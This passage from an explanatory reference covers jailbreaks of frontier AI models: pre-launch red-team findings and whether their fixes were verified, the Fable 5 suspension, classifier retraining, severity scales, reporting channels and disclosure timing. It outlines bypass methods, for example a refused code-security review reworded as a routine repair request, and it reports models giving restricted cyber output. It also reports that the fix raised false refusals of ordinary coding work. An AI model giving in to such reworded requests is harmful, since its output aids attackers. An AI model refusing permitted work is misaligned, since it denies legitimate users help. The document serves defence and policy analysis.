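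The private firms found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra, but OpenAI had changed the criteria since the launch of GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't necessarily show an improvement. In planning for Astra, OpenAI also paid more attention to narrow jailbreaks and tracked any that would enable an important step towards severe harm. One such step may be more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable.

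The safeguards section of Astra's card reports no jailbreak tests by UK AISI, so nobody outside OpenAI and UK AISI can tell whether the testers who jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round could also have jailbroken Astra. At launch, OpenAI still thought some universal jailbreaks probably existed.

On 22 September, OpenAI added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in cyber, not Critical, so it gave them the safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6. UK AISI's July warning about similar jailbreaks is therefore also relevant to these models, unless OpenAI has since strengthened those safeguards.

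As of 25 November 2026, no title on UK AISI's list of blog posts announced a jailbreak test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute's September post on Astra covered a different problem, attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation. The list also has no title about jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6, even though those tests produced the most serious findings in OpenAI's cards. The absence of a post about Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon is therefore no evidence that UK AISI found nothing, or that it didn't test them.

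### Which fixes have evidence behind them

The table sorts the findings by the evidence that was public about each fix.

| Release | Found before launch | Evidence about the fix | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (2024) | Several jailbreaks, by UK AISI | None in Raconteur's account | No fix reported |
| ChatGPT agent and other OpenAI systems (2025) | More than a dozen reports from UK AISI, some possibly after launch | Some led to changes, and OpenAI measured its monitoring against known jailbreaks | Some instances fixed, others without a reported fix |
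| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Universal cyber jailbreak, by UK AISI in six hours | UK AISI could not check the final version | Fix unverified |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber and biology jailbreaks, by other outside experts | The final version blocked all verified, high-severity ones | Instances fixed |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | OpenAI's best automated jailbreak | Success fell from 10.0% to 0% | Instance fixed |
| GPT-5.6 | Jailbreaks, by four private firms | OpenAI says it mitigated all of them | Instances fixed, on OpenAI's word |
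| GPT-5.6 | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, by UK AISI | OpenAI reports no retest of the last fixes by UK AISI, which expected similar attacks | Fix unverified |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Variations on older attacks, by OpenAI | None produced a successful exploit | Class made harder, on limited evidence |
| GPT-6 Astra | New jailbreaks, by OpenAI | Mitigations in place, with testing still under way | Fix unverified |

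The attacks with unverified fixes are also the ones that matter most. UK AISI's jailbreaks were universal, took only hours to find and worked on long tasks. Such attacks are harder to fix late in a release because, before launch, the developer has to change the safeguards, check that the change doesn't block too many honest users, and give the tester a new version. A developer can shorten the last step by agreeing at the start of testing to a retest and keeping a few days free for it.

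An unverified fix can also be better than a verified one. A developer can easily show that a new rule blocks one exact prompt, but retraining a classifier on a broad range of related attacks may make the whole class harder, even if the developer publishes no proof.

### Signs that attacks are taking longer

Comparisons between models are better evidence than any of these individual fixes that attacks are becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. For certain kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

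This is progress, but from a very low starting point. If a jailbreak used to take ten minutes, a 40-fold increase brings it to six hours and 40 minutes, about as long as UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5. That will put off someone who is merely curious, but not a criminal group that expects to make money from the result.

Comparing two models also doesn't establish a trend. The AI Security Institute doesn't name the pair in its summary, and it stresses that protection varies between models, so part of the difference may come from comparing a weakly protected model with a well-protected one. If the effort grew 40-fold every six months, an attack that took six hours in April 2026 would have taken about 28 hours by the time GPT-5.6 launched in July. The institute often needed only hours. Its extensive access to GPT-5.6's safeguards could explain some of the gap, and the 40-fold figure may not apply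 to cyber at all. Still, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and the model attacked in April give no sign that finding a universal cyber jailbreak had become much harder.

The UK government described "huge strides" in safeguards in its announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but acknowledged that every system UK AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. A developer can make an attack take 40 times as much effort without making it impossible.

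### Findings that nobody published

All of these cases became public because a developer or tester chose to disclose them, and their choices can distort the picture. Let f be the share of all findings that a developer fixes before launch, a the chance that it publishes a finding it has fixed, and b the chance that it publishes one it hasn't. Among published findings, the share with a fix is then

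fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

Suppose a developer fixes half of what testers report and publishes 80% of the fixed findings but only 20% of the others. Then 80% of the published findings will have fixes, although the developer fixed only 50% of all findings. If the developer publishes both kinds equally often, the published share is accurate, but the developer looks worse than a rival that hides its failures.

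A developer may publish fewer of the unfixed findings to avoid helping attackers or being sued. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing both the failed check on GPT-5.5 and UK AISI's expectation of further jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A company that had disclosed neither would appear to have a cleaner record.

The models that get tested are also a selected group. UK AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A developer that gives outsiders no access before launch has no outside findings to fix or disclose, and it can truthfully say that no outside tester has jailbroken its model before release. The number of disclosed jailbreaks is therefore a bad way to rank companies, because it rises with better testing as well as with weaker models.

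Even published results can be impossible to connect with a release when they leave out the models' names. Nobody can then check whether a particular developer fixed what the attackers found before its next launch. Raconteur credits UK AISI with evaluating 22 anonymised models, although the institute had published only two detailed evaluations. Raconteur's figures match those of the Gray Swan competition that UK AISI co-sponsored in 2025.

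Developers could report much more about each finding without helping attackers, including the date it was reported, the hours the tester spent, the date of the fix and whether the same tester could still bypass the safeguards afterwards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI disclosed the six hours spent and the failed retest without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

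## What happens to attacks found after launch

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can look for new attacks, and the developer has to respond while people are using the product. The developer of a hosted model can usually do this without taking it offline. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, over a jailbreak the company considered minor. Anthropic's current system for rating and reporting cyber jailbreaks grew out of that dispute.

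### The launch and the first claimed jailbreak

In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours, while CyberScoop reported 1,000, which may cover only part of the work. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks existed for every model in the industry, and that someone would probably eventually find a universal one for Fable 5.

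Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions using several AI agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained only public information. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to get dangerous material.

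Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute, because Pliny chose which screenshots to share and only Anthropic had the logs. People reviewing logs can also miss misuse they don't recognise. The leaked instructions matter less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a security risk.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of 11 June about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

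Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but complied when they reworded the request as an ordinary repair job. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

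Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat it wouldn't describe. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

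The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive barred every foreign national from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including security teams that had been using Mythos 5 for defensive work.

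Officials worried that the jailbreak gave users access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One told Axios that other models did not raise the same concern because they fell short of Mythos's level. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration first so that the government could prepare its defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

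Anthropic replied that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A rule covering every model would do that, since all models have narrow jailbreaks. The official described a rule for only the most capable models, which is easier to defend. But even that rule needs a way to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, and the government and Anthropic had not agreed on one. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner doubted security was the real motive, because the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

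### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested weaker models and found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, its own Claude Opus 4.8 and many others could spot the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All of the other models Anthropic tested, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

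This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report posed little danger, but weaker evidence about the danger of the jailbreak technique itself. Suppose weaker models can find 60 of 100 flaws, and an unprotected Fable 5 can find those and 30 more. All the models look equally capable on the 60 easy flaws, so someone has to try the jailbreak on the other 30 to learn whether it gives access to Fable 5's extra ability. The flaws in Amazon's test were known or planted, and apparently easy, so finding them couldn't show whether the technique would also work on hard ones.

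Anthropic described the behaviour as a borderline case that its safeguards block only as a precaution. That description fits the discovery of easy flaws better than the exploit code. In the categories it published after the model's return, Anthropic treats exploit development as high-risk and says Fable 5 should block it. The example may have been harmless, but the safeguards still let through a kind of output they were meant to stop.

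Moussouris supported Anthropic's position, telling Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report because the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. She was well placed to judge the report, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's AI testers, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it includes no success rate or description of the tests. Even if the summary is accurate, such general praise doesn't independently confirm that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report, or any figure for how well the fix worked. It would make the shutdown harder to justify on technical grounds, because the safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past received the same praise as their replacement.

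### The new classifier and the return

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

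Besides the classifier, the government got promises from Anthropic to give officials early access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for their tests. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, he cited progress in the negotiations and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The decision to lift the controls therefore doesn't show that officials thought the classifier alone had removed the danger.

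The fix made false refusals more common in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say by how much. The increase was hard to avoid because the jailbreak looked like an ordinary repair request, and Anthropic lists repairing simple flaws as benign. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive. In a later post, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

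It is unclear how much this fix improved security. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. So if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak revealed nothing special, the fix takes very little away from attackers. The fix helps much more if the jailbreak could also have exposed the harder flaws that only Fable 5 can find, which Anthropic's comparison didn't rule out.

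### How a developer makes a fix

Developers fix jailbreaks in hosted models mostly by training a classifier to recognise them. The cooking assistant from the start of this reference, which gave a pupil a cocktail recipe when asked for a scene with a bartender, can illustrate the steps.

Someone first has to report the attack, ideally with the whole conversation and the version of the assistant that answered. The developer then tries to reproduce it, which takes more than one attempt because the model's answers vary. If the bartender scene works one time in five, ten attempts will all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a developer who stopped there might wrongly dismiss the report. Stored conversations help. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, even though this hurts its relations with customers.

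The developer then rates the attack's severity by checking whether the scene also gets gambling tips out of the assistant, how much detail the answers contain and whether a pupil could have found the recipe elsewhere. The developer uses the rating to decide how many people should work on the fix and whether to restrict something immediately, for example by lowering the classifier's blocking threshold for plays until a better fix is ready.

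The developer then writes new training examples, usually with the help of another language model. A single example would only teach the classifier to recognise one bartender, so the developer might use a few thousand, with different settings, characters, drinks and languages, to teach it to recognise a recipe even when it appears in a play. The classifier also needs harmless examples that look similar, such as a bartender who complains about the weather, or it may learn to block every scene set in a bar.

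After retraining, the developer tests the classifier on variations it hasn't seen and on ordinary traffic. A small rise in false refusals can affect a lot of people. If a coding product receives ten million requests a day and the update mistakenly blocks another 0.1% of them, that is 10,000 honest requests blocked a day. If attackers try the jailbreak 200 times a day, that is 50 for every attempt. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people can get from the attack, so a wrong severity rating at the start can lead to a bad decision about the update.

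If the update's results are good enough, the developer releases it to all users, watches for complaints, and adds the attack to the list it tests future models against.

### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024), an early experiment, tested whether a developer could block a whole class of attacks after seeing only a few. The researchers gave their defences a handful of examples of several jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote many more attacks in the same style, a step they called proliferation. The best of their five methods used these extra attacks to train a classifier of incoming requests.

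With only one example of each attack strategy, that method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of variants less like the examples by a factor of more than 15. An attack that used to work 60% of the time would work less than 0.25% of the time in its familiar form and less than 4% of the time as a variant.

The gap between those two factors reflects how much harder it is to block a whole class of attacks than the one attack that was reported. Even the smaller factor is a large improvement from so little information. But the attacks in the experiment came from a fixed set, and nobody redesigned them after studying the retrained classifier, as a determined attacker would. *Rapid Response* therefore shows that a developer can learn a lot from one report, but it doesn't show that the attacker will need much longer to find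 the next jailbreak.

AI Frontiers complains that the public and policymakers can't tell how quickly companies respond in practice, and that developers set their own timetables without guaranteeing that they will act on a finding. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had a new classifier within 18 days of the directive. But the model was offline and the government was waiting, so an ordinary report may get much less attention. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start on preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but the promise includes no deadline for finishing them. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

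### Old attacks on new models

A fix can disappear when a developer releases its next model, because the developer has to repeat the safety training and may have to retrain its classifiers. Unless the developer tests the new model against old attacks, it may not notice that one works again.

One jailbreak shows how much companies differ. A researcher wrote it in September 2025 by combining techniques that others had published. The researcher got it working reliably on one model in two or three hours, and within about three days had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models of the time. The researcher later tested it on 23 models with 179 harmful requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered all of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 answered none. Grok 4 had been among the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025, but Grok 4.5 gave only one partly harmful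 answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its reasoning switched off, still answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyberattacks.

Newer models from Anthropic and SpaceXAI resisted an attack that had worked on their predecessors, but it isn't clear whether either company had fixed that specific attack or had just improved its safeguards overall. Resisting one old prompt is weak evidence that a model will resist similar ones. FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in any other model it tested, mostly using techniques from public sources.

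Those jailbreaks all failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so old attacks persist more because a fix at one company doesn't reach the others than because nobody can stop them. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable model that people can access.

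### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one, three levels below it, and a company should be willing to leave a hundred low-rated findings waiting while it deals with one critical finding.

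The rating adds up scores for added capability, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. If the added capability score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy to use or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if, for example, a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the rating changes over time. Log4Shell is a severe flaw in Log4j, which a huge number of programs used to keep records of their activity. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because of the capability it gave the attacker. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today scores zero for added capability and rates CJS-0,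 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum published its own draft in November 2026, which uses similar factors and the same kind of moving baseline. Kumari reports that the Forum will test the draft on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the draft before then.

| | Anthropic's CJS scale | The Forum's draft |
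|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Top capability score | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | The jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Lowest score for breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one specific action or target |
| Lowest score for ease of discovery | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure |
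| How the scores combine | The total is a minimum that judgement can raise | The capability score limits the rest from below and above |

The two drafts could lead to different scores for a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a moderately capable model. Under the Forum's wording, it might get the top capability score because the model keeps all its ability, provided that this gives attackers more than they already have. Under Anthropic's, the jailbroken model would need to produce expert-level work to get that score. The drafts also treat secrecy differently. Under Anthropic's, a jailbreak can get a lower discovery score because the person who found it has agreed to keep it secret, even if someone else could find it in an afternoon.

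Neither scale would have settled the argument over Fable 5. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the jailbreak in Amazon's report scores zero for added capability and is merely informational. If the technique could have revealed flaws that only Fable 5 can find, its ease of use would quickly raise the rating. Both sides could have used the same scale and reached opposite results, because the score for added capability depends on a test that somebody has to run, but they would at least have known which test to argue about.

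### Where outsiders can report

Developers can fix only the attacks they know about. An AI Frontiers survey of reporting channels, published in August 2026, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, had tried to report a jailbreak himself.

| Channel | Who can use it | Conditions |
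|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers |
| Anthropic, weapons-related bounty | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, unless it consents |
| OpenAI, weapons-related bounty | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
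| Google, buttons and forms in its products | Any user | No acknowledgement, and no way to follow what happens |
| SpaceXAI, safety email address | Anyone | No stated process |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. The company may still have acted on his report, since developers can fix an attack without telling the person who reported it. But he couldn't tell whether to keep waiting, warn someone else or send the report again.

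Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That is accurate for a whole class of attack, but a developer can block a particular jailbreak much sooner, and the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that one example can help block many others. Slow repairs also don't justify having no proper way to receive reports. Google's "thumbs-down" button lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but has no space to explain the technique that produced it.

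Researchers who look for jailbreaks without joining a programme also take a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use, and the promises not to sue that protect people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, people who find jailbreaks may sell them on the black market. Others may publish them out of frustration.

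AI Frontiers suggests that Anthropic opened its cyber programme because the government intervened, and has kept its weapons programme closed because nobody has applied similar pressure. The timing supports this. There is also a safety reason to treat the two differently: leaked instructions for exploiting a software flaw become much less useful once the software company repairs it, while leaked instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous. That justifies keeping the answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't say, a year later, that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

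### A shared clearinghouse

The article's longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, rate them by one published standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. It would also use money from the developers to pay finders, and publish how long each company took to fix its models.

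Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of flaws in ordinary software, coordinated repairs between companies and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.

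A clearinghouse would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. It isn't clear whether current bounty agreements allow someone who reports such an attack to OpenAI to warn Google too. The Frontier Model Forum has an information-sharing arrangement for its members, but outsiders can't see how much they use it. In the Fable 5 case, a neutral body could have run the comparison with weaker models before the government had to decide.

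A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would be a target for theft, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be extremely valuable. Developers that funded the clearinghouse could press it to be lenient, so it would need control over its own ratings and publication dates. A company that refused to take part might also look better than one whose failures appeared in the statistics.

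### What secrecy protects

There is a good case for keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, including people who could never have found it, and it may also work on other companies' models.

That protection weakens with time because other people are looking for jailbreaks too. The researcher behind the September 2025 jailbreak later learned that Pliny had independently built one from a similar idea. As an illustration, if there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker finds the same jailbreak, the chance that one has found it is about 7% after a week and 60% after 90 days. A developer that fixes the jailbreak within a week has protected its users. If the fix takes three months, the delay in disclosure has mostly protected the developer's reputation, because an attacker probably has the jailbreak by then and the public still doesn't know about it.

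In ordinary cybersecurity, researchers traditionally kept a flaw private for a few months and then published it. Developers of hosted models should often need less time to release a fix, because they can update every user at once. Waiting to publish helps less when a model's weights are public, because existing copies never receive the fix and a working prompt will keep working on them. It also helps less when one company has fixed a jailbreak that still works on a rival's model.

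Both difficulties concern the prompt and the harmful answers, which AI Frontiers would keep confidential anyway. It proposes letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. A developer could also publish the date of each report, its severity, the date of the fix and the result of a retest. An attacker would learn very little from those details, but customers could see whether serious jailbreaks keep working for three days or three months.
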